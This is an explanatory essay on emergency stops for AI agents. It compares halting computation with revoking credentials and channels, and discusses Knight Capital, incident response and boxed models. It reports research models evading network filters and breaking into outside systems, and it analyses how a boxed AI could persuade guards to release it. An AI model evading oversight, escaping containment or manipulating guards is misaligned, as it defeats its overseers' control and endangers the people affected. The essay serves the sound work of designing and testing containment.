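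Physical processes can also continue after power is removed. An oven stays hot, and a raised load can fall if the hoist has no brake. Some equipment, such as a pump that cools a chemical reactor, is more dangerous when it stops. Engineers therefore choose each machine's stop category after assessing its risks. A single switch that cuts power to every actuator in a factory could itself cause accidents.

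### Limiting channels in advance

ISO 13850 treats the emergency stop as a supplement to guards and other protective measures, which have to be in place before anything goes wrong. After AI models under test took unsanctioned actions on the open internet, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, similarly said that relying on detection after an incident would not be enough.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out how to apply this to an AI system's channels. It distinguishes affordances, the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, from permissions, its authorisations to use them. The workshop agent's connection to the bank is an affordance, and the rule that it may pay up to €2,000 without approval is a permission.

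Stix and colleagues say the operator should first ask whether the task requires each affordance. The workshop's agent might only need to prepare payments for the owner to send. If it does need the payment tool, the operator should consider every action the tool makes possible. A tool with a free field for the account number can pay anyone, but a menu of known suppliers would limit payments to those suppliers. The operator should then grant the minimum permissions for the task, weighing the benefits of wider permissions against the risk of less human oversight. Stix and colleagues also warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more affordances and permissions.

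Stix and colleagues concentrate on these external limits because researchers do not agree on which capabilities would let a system escape human control, or at what level they become dangerous. An operator can remove a payment tool without settling either question. Stix and colleagues also recommend forgoing some deployments, especially where a malfunction would have severe consequences and leave little time to respond.

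Chan and colleagues address the same problem with measures outside the agent. They compare training a model to behave well to training drivers, and their own proposals to traffic lights and speed cameras. They reason that restricting an agent's interactions also restricts the harm it can do. One proposal is a certificate, revocable by its issuer, that records which tools an agent may use and how much autonomy it has. Another is an oversight layer that lets a user intervene in the agent's actions. They also propose rollbacks, which void or undo actions and so address some of the effects that remain after a cut. An operator can benefit from oversight layers and rollbacks immediately, but identifiers for agents are of little use until the services they visit recognise them.

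Some of these limits can tighten automatically. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Such a rule might withdraw the workshop agent's payment tool after three orders to new payees in an hour, before the owner noticed anything.

The main objection is that an agent without channels loses most of its use. Chan and colleagues distinguish agents from chatbots by agents' direct interaction with the world. If the workshop's agent can't log in, send email or pay, it can do little more than describe the invoice. Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic pressure to give systems wider affordances and permissions. If they are right, many operators will loosen the limits that Stix and colleagues recommend. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced systems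 have, or could acquire, enough access to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong.

How much a limit reduces an agent's usefulness depends heavily on the task. If the workshop receives 40 invoices a month and the owner takes a minute to approve each payment, she loses 40 minutes a month and keeps most of the benefit. An agent that repairs servers overnight loses much of its value if every repair has to wait until morning. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would avoid some of these hard cases but rule out much of the work that companies most want to automate. The NCSC's advice is easier to reconcile with commercial use. It suggests running agents during office hours at first, when staff can watch them, and extending to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

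## Speed, side effects and proof of the two kinds of stop

Limits set in advance sometimes fail. The operator then has to decide whether to first stop the agent's computation or cut off its means of action, and neither choice is better in every respect.

| | Halt | Cut |
|---|---|---|
| Time to take effect | Almost immediate on a known machine, but finding every machine takes time | Almost immediate if the service checks each request, otherwise up to the token's lifetime |
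| Damage to others | Other work on the same machine or model stops | Anyone sharing the credential or connection loses it |
| Reversal | Restart the program and work out what it had finished | Restore access after clearing any waiting requests |
| Evidence | Switching off erases working memory | Memory survives, but the running program can alter it |
| Proof for an outsider | Hard for one agent, easier for a whole building | Easy for one channel, hard for all of them |

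### How many actions each stop allows

Suppose an online shop's agent issues refunds, and a fault makes it refund orders that nobody complained about. It makes 20 refunds a minute, averaging €30 each. The agent runs on a dozen rented machines, and staff need 30 minutes to find and shut down all of them. Revoking the agent's credential for the payment service takes 2 minutes.

If the service checks the credential at every request, revocation limits the damage to 40 refunds, worth €1,200. The halt would allow 600, worth €18,000, assuming the remaining machines take over the work of those already stopped. But if the service accepts signed tokens for 60 minutes, and the agent obtained a new one just as the fault began, revocation has no effect until minute 60. The agent can then make 1,200 refunds, worth €36,000, half of which the slow halt would prevent.

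An agent that takes *r* actions a minute will take *r* × *t* actions before a stop that takes effect at minute *t*. In the shop's case, revocation at minute 2 stops the agent before the halt does only if the token has less than 28 minutes left. Staff may not know how long the token has left, so they should probably start both at once, which limits the damage to at most 600 refunds.

Doing both helps even more when an agent uses several services. If 15 of the 20 actions a minute go to a service that checks every request and 5 go to one that accepts the hour-long token, revocation alone allows 330 actions, the halt alone allows 600, and the two together allow 180.

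Some products combine both kinds of stop. According to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, the security firm CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch terminates an agent, blocks it from launching again and cuts off its access to the company network. Ariel Parnes of the security firm Mitiga told Cybernews that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop.

The better first step therefore depends on the installation. If the shop's agent ran on one office computer, someone could close the program within a minute, after it had issued 20 refunds. Operators can measure these times before an incident, but many haven't. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time.

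Counting actions also treats them all as equally harmful. An agent that sends the customer database to a stranger does most of the damage in one action, so a stop 2 minutes later is too late to prevent it.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A well-documented example of a slow stop comes from the stock market. On 1 August 2012, a program at the US broker Knight Capital began sending unintended orders. The program did not use an AI model. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the sequence of events.

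Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In the days before the failure, a technician installing new code missed one of the router's eight servers. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. In 2005 Knight had also moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and nobody had tested the function since.

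When orders with the flag reached the eighth server, it kept sending smaller orders without registering that the exchanges had already filled them. Before trading opened at 9:30, a Knight system had sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

Over about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into millions of smaller ones, which produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and owed about $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74. It eventually lost over $460 million on these positions. Other investors got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

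Knight's staff tried to find the fault while SMARS remained connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Disconnecting SMARS would have required no diagnosis, so a wrong guess about the cause could not have made the problem worse. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. It also found that Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when the router itself behaved abnormally.

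The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset financial limits. Knight checked orders before they reached SMARS, the component that failed, but the SEC found that it had no adequate control immediately before SMARS sent orders to the market. The account that collected the unmatched trades had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block any orders. Senior staff saw the positions grow on a monitoring tool that did not display the limits.

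Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

For an AI agent, the equivalent control would sit between the agent program and the outside service. A refund limit enforced there would still work if the agent program had a fault. But even a perfect control there only prevents further actions. After Knight stopped sending orders, it still had to get rid of billions of dollars' worth of positions.

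### Automatic stops and false alarms

An automatic trigger acts without waiting for a person to decide. Knight had one that shut down trading in certain strategies of a single trading group when losses passed a limit, but SMARS had nothing similar.

In a letter to members of Congress dated 2 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working towards monitoring systems that could automatically shut down AI activity when they detected severe problems, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a 'kill switch' after an AI escaped*. Its staff currently have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, and the shop's agent could issue another 600 refunds in that time.

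Automatic stops can also fail. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* describes a training run on 20 September in which an OpenAI research model got around network filters and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it 3 minutes later. The automatic stop did not work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers ended it by hand. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff may have assumed that nothing serious was wrong because the automatic stop had not acted. Operators who use automatic stops therefore also need a rule for stopping a run by hand when the automatic stop does nothing.

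OpenAI has since introduced Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping its research models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each research job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks whether the job is still authorised before generating output. To handle the volume of requests, the software stores recent authorisations for a short time, which causes the delay. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that the research program may keep running but gets no more output from the model. Control Room therefore stops inference, but the program can still carry out tool calls it has already received.

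At 20 actions a minute, a 35-second delay allows about 12 more actions. Knight's router averaged nearly 1,500 trades a second, so the same delay would allow about 52,000 trades. The delay begins only after a person or a monitoring model decides to stop the job. In the September case, 18 minutes passed before a person acknowledged the alert.

If the decision to stop a run is automatic, false alarms will stop some harmless runs. A monitor that watches 10,000 runs a day and wrongly flags one in 1,000 would stop 10 harmless runs a day. If one run a week were dangerous, staff would see 70 false alarms for every real one, and might start to ignore the alerts or raise the threshold for a stop. OpenAI has not published figures on how many false alerts have led to interventions, according to CIOL.

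Failing to stop a system can also cause harm. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff decided that an alert about agents scanning its research network did not require them to stop the evaluation, as OpenAI disclosed in its August technical report. About two weeks later, agents in OpenAI's cyber evaluations broke into Hugging Face.

Operators can limit the harm from both errors by using a narrow cut when the evidence is weak and a halt when it is strong. If the monitor is wrong, restoring one credential is usually easier than restarting a long training run. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) makes a related distinction. It recommends responding to accidental loss of control with automatic circuit-breakers that operators can quickly reset, and to a system that works to undermine human control with deliberate, authorised escalation.

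Control Room can also stop harmless work. If a fault or an attacker disables it, all requests to the models fail until it is running again, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI had already applied this arrangement to research on its most advanced models and planned to extend it to the rest within days. A research laboratory can probably tolerate such interruptions, but a hospital that relied on a model might not be able to.

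### Damage to others and reversal

A halt affects everything that depends on the stopped computation. If the shop's rented machines also run its website, shutting them down closes the shop. Withdrawing a hosted model affects far more people. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that businesses' workflows "could be disrupted overnight". Smaller companies may suffer most, because they are more likely to depend on a single model.

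Cutting off an agent's access usually affects fewer other systems and users than stopping its computation, provided the agent has its own credential. But either kind of stop can leave a task half done. If the agent cancels a customer's order and then loses access to the payment service before issuing the refund, the customer has neither the goods nor the money until someone notices.

Restoring a credential may take only a minute, but the agent keeps computing after it loses access. If its program saves failed requests and retries them, up to 560 refunds could build up in the 28 minutes between revocation and halt. All of them could go through as soon as someone restores access, so staff need to clear the queue first. A halted program builds up no backlog, but staff have to check its last refund against the payment service's records.

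### Why responders isolate a machine before switching it off

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under it, responders first contain an incident, then eradicate its cause, and then recover.

Either kind of stop can contain an incident. Nelson and colleagues' examples include cutting off a compromised machine by moving it to an isolated network and halting an infected container (a program packaged with the files it needs). Eradication removes whatever would let the incident resume, for example by deleting malware, disabling breached accounts and fixing vulnerabilities. With an AI agent, responders would also look for scheduled jobs and extra keys it had created. Recovery restores systems from clean backups and confirms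 that they work normally.

This is general cybersecurity guidance. Nelson's May 2026 presentation, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, discusses how NIST might update it for AI.

Responders often isolate a machine before switching it off, because losing power erases its working memory. That memory can contain running programs, open connections and encryption keys that aren't stored on the disk. For an agent, it may also contain the latest model outputs and tool results, if the program hasn't saved them yet. Isolating the machine first lets responders copy its memory while the agent can't reach other systems over the network.

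The drawback is that the agent is still running and could delete files or alter its own logs. If it is already destroying data, switching off the machine immediately may be better. Many rented machines are virtual, which means that software simulates a whole computer. An operator can suspend a virtual machine and save its memory to disk, which halts the agent and preserves the evidence but doesn't capture anything on the model provider's servers.

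Operators can also protect the evidence beforehand. Nelson and colleagues recommend constantly copying logs to a small number of dedicated servers, where an agent on the original machine should not be able to change them. Switching off the machine then destroys less evidence. OpenAI reported that when it found agents had compromised its store of software components, it took the store offline on 5 July, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

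### What an outsider can verify

The organisation at the other end of a channel can confirm that the channel has been cut. The shop's payment service can see that it is refusing the agent's requests, and an auditor could try the old credential to check that it fails. Neither needs access to the shop's computers. But this only proves that one channel is closed. To verify that no others were open, an outsider would need a complete list of the agent's channels, and the shop itself may not have such a list.

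A halt is harder to confirm from outside. If requests stop arriving, the agent may have halted, lost its connection, switched to another service or run out of work. An electricity meter can help confirm the shutdown of a whole data centre, because thousands of busy chips draw far more power than idle ones, but stopping one agent on a shared server makes no noticeable difference to the reading. Even if a building has no power, a copy of the model may still be running somewhere else.

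An outside evaluator could test a system like Control Room by starting a harmless job, ordering it to stop and measuring the time until the last output. According to CIOL, OpenAI has published no independent results of this kind, so the 35-second figure comes from the company alone. The test would also cover only jobs that Control Room tracks. The Insider reports that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system, and an evaluator would need to examine those checks as well.

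### Whether a cut only postpones the problem

Cutting off an AI system's means of action may only postpone the harm, because the agent can look for another channel while its computation continues. If it finds one, the harm resumes.

The postponement is still useful if staff can find the agent's machines before the agent finds a new channel. In the shop's case, staff need 28 minutes after the revocation to find them. An agent that can act only through the refund tool is unlikely to find another way to pay in that time. An agent with a command line and open internet access might try another channel within seconds, so staff should also restrict its network access.

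Revoking the credential can also help staff find machines that are still active, because the payment service's logs can include the internet address each refused request came from. If the agent uses a proxy, though, the logs may include only the proxy's address.

A halt may also only postpone the problem, because the weights and the agent's saved state usually survive it. Gruetzemacher accepts that a system may survive in containment for a while, but argues that responders must remove the threat before they lift the containment, or they will face it again. For the faulty refund agent, correcting the program is probably enough. An adversarial system could be much harder to remove because, he warns, it might leave dormant copies on other devices.

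Containment can end too early, as it did at OpenAI in July. After taking the component store offline, OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. OpenAI says that from the next day, agents used a different, previously unknown weakness in the same software to reach the internet.

A cut meant to gain time should also have a deadline for the halt, because that time is easy to waste. Nelson and colleagues warn that deliberately leaving an attacker active to watch it can be dangerous, because the attacker may gain more access or compromise other systems. They suggest considering how long each containment measure should last, from an emergency workaround that staff must remove within hours to a permanent solution.

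In other cases the operator wants the computation to continue and the cut to last. After the September incident, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. According to The Insider, the company resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

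## Whether a model with no connection is harmless

A model without internet access can do much less to the outside world than a connected one. A stronger claim is that a model with no connection cannot harm anyone. The argument for it has four premises:

1. All harm from a model falls on something outside its computation.
2. A model can affect things outside its computation only through a channel.
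3. An offline model has no channel.
4. The model will stay offline.

If premises 1 to 3 hold, the model is harmless now, and if premise 4 also holds, it stays harmless. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects either conclusion has to reject a premise.

### Harm inside the computation

A model with no connection to the outside world could still cause harm if its computation contained someone who could be harmed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised this possibility in *Superintelligence* (2014) and called it "mind crime". *Mindcrime*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, gives the example of a system trying to predict a man called Fred. The system might consider thousands or millions of hypotheses about Fred, each a working model of him. If some of those models are detailed enough to be conscious, a model in which Fred is miserable could be a miserable person.

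Cutting the network would not help such a person, because the computation continues. A halt would end the suffering, but it might itself be a harm, since Arbital equates stopping and erasing a conscious program with murder. An operator who suspends the machine and saves its memory can resume the program later, so this may be closer to an anaesthetic than to a killing. But switching off the power would destroy any version of Fred that existed only in working memory.

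Some writers now use the term more broadly. Nathan Rourke's book *Mind Crime* (2025) defines it as "the potential abuse, exploitation, and suffering of 'digital minds'", according to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas. This definition seems to cover mistreatment by human users too. Isolation could make such mistreatment worse, because no provider can see what the owner of an offline model does with it.

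Sceptics reply that a program only represents suffering. The philosopher John Searle pointed out in 1980 that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and he thought that a simulated mind likewise understands nothing. Defenders of digital minds answer that simulating some things produces the real thing, since a simulated calculator really does add. The two sides disagree about whether simulated pain would be real pain, and no experiment can currently settle this.

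A narrower doubt is whether Fred's case applies to current systems. It requires something like his actual mental processes, but a language model that writes a paragraph about an unhappy man may represent very little of him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has suggested looking for a test that sorts programs into "definitely not a person" and "don't know". Developers could then avoid the doubtful programs without first solving the problem of consciousness, but a useful test seems very hard to find.

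In *The Interests of Digital Minds*, Bostrom asks readers to be open to the possibility that some digital beings have moral status. He favours easy precautions when it is unclear whether anyone could be harmed, and saving an agent's state before deleting it would probably be one. This leaves the premise unproven but does not refute it, and most operators have more immediate reasons to doubt that an offline model is harmless.

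### People, disks and cables

By definition, a model needs some channel to affect anything outside itself. An offline model lacks only a network link, so it may still have other channels.

Suppose the workshop's owner installs an open-weight model on the office computer and unplugs the router for good. The bookkeeper still reads the screen, copies the month's payment file to a USB stick and uploads it from home. The driver follows the delivery notes from the office printer. If a cable runs from the computer to the cutting machine, the model's output can move a blade without any network.

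Removable media can carry destructive code into an isolated plant. Stuxnet, malware that security researchers identified in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. It reached the plant's control computers, probably on USB sticks, even though the plant had no internet connection. People wrote Stuxnet, but code from a model could travel the same way. Running hardware also gives off heat, sound and radio waves, which a suitable receiver nearby could in principle read.

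The owner can remove the cables, block the USB ports and disconnect the printer, but the model is useless unless someone reads its output. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom considered an "Oracle AI", a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

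The danger from a model with no connection comes from its answers. It might use them to flatter, bribe or blackmail a reader into giving it more access. It might also give bad advice, which can do harm even if the reader follows every security rule. If the workshop's model recommends a cheaper glue that fails in cold weather, a staircase may collapse.

An operator can narrow this channel by restricting the form of the answers. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, so 20 of them carry about as much data as two or three characters of stored text, which is too little for a program or a persuasive letter. However, a single wrong answer can cause harm if the question is whether a bridge will hold. The restriction also rules out much of what people want from a model, such as a contract or a repair plan.

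### Talking a guard into opening the box

Confining an AI system in this way is called boxing. The best-known evidence on whether a boxed AI could persuade a person to release it comes from games that Yudkowsky began in 2002. He played the AI, and another person played the gatekeeper, who could release the AI just by agreeing to. They exchanged text messages for at least two hours. The gatekeeper had to stay in the conversation, and Yudkowsky could not offer real payment for his release. He won the first two games. By his own account, he then played three more for stakes of thousands of dollars, winning one and losing two.

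Five games with volunteers can't establish how often a guard would fail. The players kept the conversations private, so nobody else can check what persuaded the gatekeepers who gave in. The gatekeepers also knew that no dangerous system existed, so they risked at most a sum of money by giving in, while a real guard would risk much more. On the other hand, the player in the box had only human abilities. The games give reason to distrust a guard who feels certain of holding out, but they are weak evidence of how a trained guard would respond to an actual model.

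Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) have since compared how persuasive leading models and human persuaders are, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for a median of 14 minutes with a model or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated the position again. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a model or a person. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

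Most groups of human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, four of them world champions, helped choose the topics and did an average of eight hours of paid research. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The table gives each human group's effect on agreement compared with the control group, and the models' lead over each human group.

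| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (percentage points) | Models' lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Of the participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking with a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

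The models' lead seems to come mostly from how much information they supply. They wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally associated with persuasion.

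The operator of an isolated model could likewise cap the length and speed of its replies. This would reduce the model's ability to persuade people but not eliminate it, because the slowed models were still about as persuasive as coached elite debaters.

Most of the effect faded with time. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the models' effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. This fading may not help much when a model is trying to persuade a guard, though, because the guard only has to agree for long enough to open the box, and regretting it months later would not undo that.

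These experiments did not test whether an isolated model could persuade a guard to let it out. The researchers instructed the models to persuade, so the results do not show whether a model would try without being asked. Participants had no duty to resist and no colleague to consult, and they broke no rule by changing their minds about a policy or giving away a few pence. A guard would know that the messages came from an AI system and might be suspicious. The experiments also used hosted models whose weights are not public, though that difference may not last long, since open-weight models are only a few months behind.

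### More than one guard

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* (2025), the RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as a side channel, a way around a security system's formal protections. They point out that an attempt to persuade someone may fail, and that a failed attempt may expose the AI system. They suggest requiring several people to authorise an action, or splitting a secret among several people so that nobody can use it alone.

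A hypothetical example shows what this might achieve. Suppose a guard gives in to any one attempt with probability *p* = 0.1, and opening the box requires *k* = 3 guards who decide independently. One attempt on all three then succeeds with probability *p*^*k* = 0.001. A patient system could keep trying, however, and over *n* = 1,000 attempts the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*^*k*)^*n* = 1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%.

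Detection makes a much larger difference. If someone reports half of the failed attempts, and the operator halts the system at the first report, the chance that the system ever succeeds is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.5) ≈ 0.2%.

The calculation depends on the guards being independent. Three guards who read the same argument might all find it convincing. In the worst case, the second and third add no protection, and each attempt still has a 10% chance of success. Guards with different employers and training would be harder to persuade with the same argument. Guards also need to recognise an attempt to report it. A system that gives excellent answers for a year may never arouse suspicion, and by then the guards may want to connect it themselves.

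### How long a model stays offline

A model that is offline on one machine now may not stay offline. Many laptops rejoin known Wi-Fi networks automatically. Someone at the workshop might plug the router back in to install an update, or because the owner finds the model so useful that they want it to send email. If the chance of reconnection is 2% a month, the chance that the machine is still offline after *t* months is 0.98^*t*, which falls below half within three years.

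People can also copy the weights to another machine. An open-weight model with 27 billion weights, like the Qwen model that Biyani and colleagues tested, takes up 13.5 gigabytes at four bits per weight. That fits on a cheap USB stick, and copying it at 100 megabytes a second takes a little over two minutes. The office computer would remain offline while the copy ran on a connected machine elsewhere.

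No single owner can keep every copy of a published model offline. Barnett and colleagues warn that once the weights of a powerful model reach malicious actors or the public, preventing their use becomes very difficult. One measure they list is developing models that run only on specific hardware, which would make a leaked copy hard to use, but they place it in their lowest category of technological readiness.

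An offline model's output can also cause harm after the model has been deleted. Suppose the model writes a script on Friday to update the prices on the workshop's website, but a mistake in the script sets every price to zero. If the owner deletes the model on Saturday and copies the script to the web server on Monday, the script will still cause the harm. Someone could likewise carry out a written plan long after the model produced it.

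Isolation gives the owner time to inspect the model's output. She could run the script on a spare computer first and would probably notice the zeros. Subtler faults are harder to catch, and people often use models to write code because they lack the time or skill to write it themselves, which also makes the code hard for them to check.

### Whether limits on channels are enough

Disagreement about limits on channels is sharpest for systems far more capable than people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue for such limits in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment, and would restrict its power. They would also place defences where the harm would occur. A mail filter can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it, and whether or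 not the model was online, so this kind of defence doesn't depend on keeping a model isolated.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater look for defences based on limits that no amount of intelligence can remove. They consider two people, Alice and Bob, whose message an AI called AIvan tries to intercept. As AIvan's assumed abilities grow, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, Alice and Bob move their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals and adopt encryption that should withstand quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a truly random key that is as long as the message and never reused. Without the key, the encrypted text is equally compatible with every message of the same length, so AIvan can't work out the right one however intelligent it is.

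Vermeer and Heitzenrater want to force an attacker to use more time, computing and energy, and to give defenders a better chance of noticing the attack, but they do not promise perfect containment. Gruetzemacher, who builds on their work, explains that such defences would push a superintelligent system towards methods, such as persuasion, that have a significant chance of failing or being detected. He would extend the approach to infrastructure by giving autonomous machines hardware that enforces cryptographic authorisation, and by giving people control of physical switches that rapidly shut down energy systems.

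These defences do not protect people from an isolated model's answers. A one-time pad keeps a secret from the AI, but someone must still read the AI's answers for the model to be useful.

MIRI's researchers doubt that limits on channels would hold against a far more capable system. In his 2008 essay *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky wrote that boundaries work much better for boiling kettles than for minds faster and smarter than our own. He considered a powerful system that does not share human values very frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions". *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, concludes that no available tool could reliably prevent disaster. Vermeer and Heitzenrater explicitly oppose the book's outlook.

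There is a good case for this pessimism. The system needs only one channel that its defender failed to anticipate. OpenAI's agents found such a channel in July, though they were far from superintelligent. People would also want to act on a superintelligent system's answers, including designs that nobody could fully check. Ignoring the answers would be safer but would defeat the purpose of building the system.

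Barnett and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, concentrate on the computation. They would restrict chips, training and inference, and where possible prevent anyone from training a dangerous model. They argue that regulating such a model after its release would require much more invasive measures and might not be possible.

Part of the dispute is about how close real installations can get to the isolation that physics allows. Stuxnet probably crossed the air gap on USB sticks that people carried. A defence that is sound in theory can fail because somebody is in a hurry, and a more capable system would be better at exploiting such lapses. Supporters of limits can reply that Stuxnet was expensive and specialised, and that security engineering normally tries to make attacks harder and more expensive.

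They also differ over how much failure is tolerable. Suppose each of 1,000 installations has a 0.2% chance of an escape, as in the example with three guards. The chance that at least one system gets out is 1 − 0.998^1,000, or about 86%. That risk may be acceptable if people can contain an escaped system and repair the damage, but it clearly is not if a single escape could lead to human extinction, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

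For current models, the case for limits seems stronger, provided operators maintain them and check what leaves the machine. For systems far beyond human ability, neither side has direct evidence, and Vermeer and Heitzenrater present their claim as a hypothesis that researchers still have to formalise and test.

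## Harms that need only local computation

How well isolation protects people depends on what else a model's output needs before it can cause harm. A malicious script needs a computer, instructions for a weapon need a person with materials and skill, and a steering command needs a motor. Some images need nothing more, because they are illegal as soon as the file exists. In all these cases the model can run on local hardware, so no provider can withdraw it, and disconnecting the machine from the network does not stop the computation.

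### Images that are illegal to make

An offender can commit a crime by generating sexual abuse images of children on a computer with no network connection, because making or possessing the file can itself be the offence. *Harm without limits* (2026), a report by the Internet Watch Foundation, a UK body that finds such images online and works to remove them, explains that UK law bans generating them even when they are entirely synthetic.

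Many offenders seem to prefer running models locally. IWF calls open-source models their "tool of choice" because the models run locally and nobody moderates the output. Its analysts have seen dark-web forums ban members for using hosted services, for fear that the provider could identify them. A provider's ability to monitor customers and cut them off therefore deters offenders, but it may only push them towards offline models.

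In October 2026 IWF (2026) announced that it had found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian, gives the counts as 6,310 and just over 4,500, so the monthly average nearly tripled. These figures cover only still images, and IWF also identified 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

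All of these figures measure distribution. IWF's analysts count what they find online or what the public reports to them, so an image that never leaves an offline computer is not counted. IWF warns that models and image collections on offline devices and encrypted networks lead people to underestimate the problem. Some of the increase could also come from more searching and reporting.

Cutting off an offender's network access can stop their computer from sending files, but the model can go on making them, and the offender can carry them elsewhere on a USB stick. Cutting off payments affects only people who sell the material, and it may fail even against them. One advert that the IWF quotes accepted only Litecoin, a cryptocurrency with no issuer who could freeze it.

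IWF argues that private creation also does harm. Offenders adapt models to the likenesses of real victims, so new images of a survivor can appear years after the abuse ended. IWF also cites a 2021 survey by the Finnish organisation Protect Children, in which 44% of 5,171 respondents said that viewing abuse material had made them think about seeking contact with a child, and 37% said they had sought contact. The survey was anonymous and its respondents were already looking for such material, so it can't show that viewing it caused the contact. Few of them can have seen AI-generated images by 2021. But IWF says there is no evidence that synthetic images are a safe substitute, and the survey doesn't provide any.

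### What the EU ban covers

According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), from 2 December 2026 the EU will ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, as well as the images themselves.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that adds this ban to the AI Act, prohibits providers from releasing a system intended for such material. It also prohibits them from releasing a system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates the material without significant technical modification, unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards. Deployers may not use any system to make the material, including by bypassing the safeguards of a lawful system.

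The ban may keep some models off the market, but it can't remove a copy that someone has already downloaded. If an offender makes a significant technical modification himself, the original provider may not be liable. The ban on use may not apply to the offender either, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activity.

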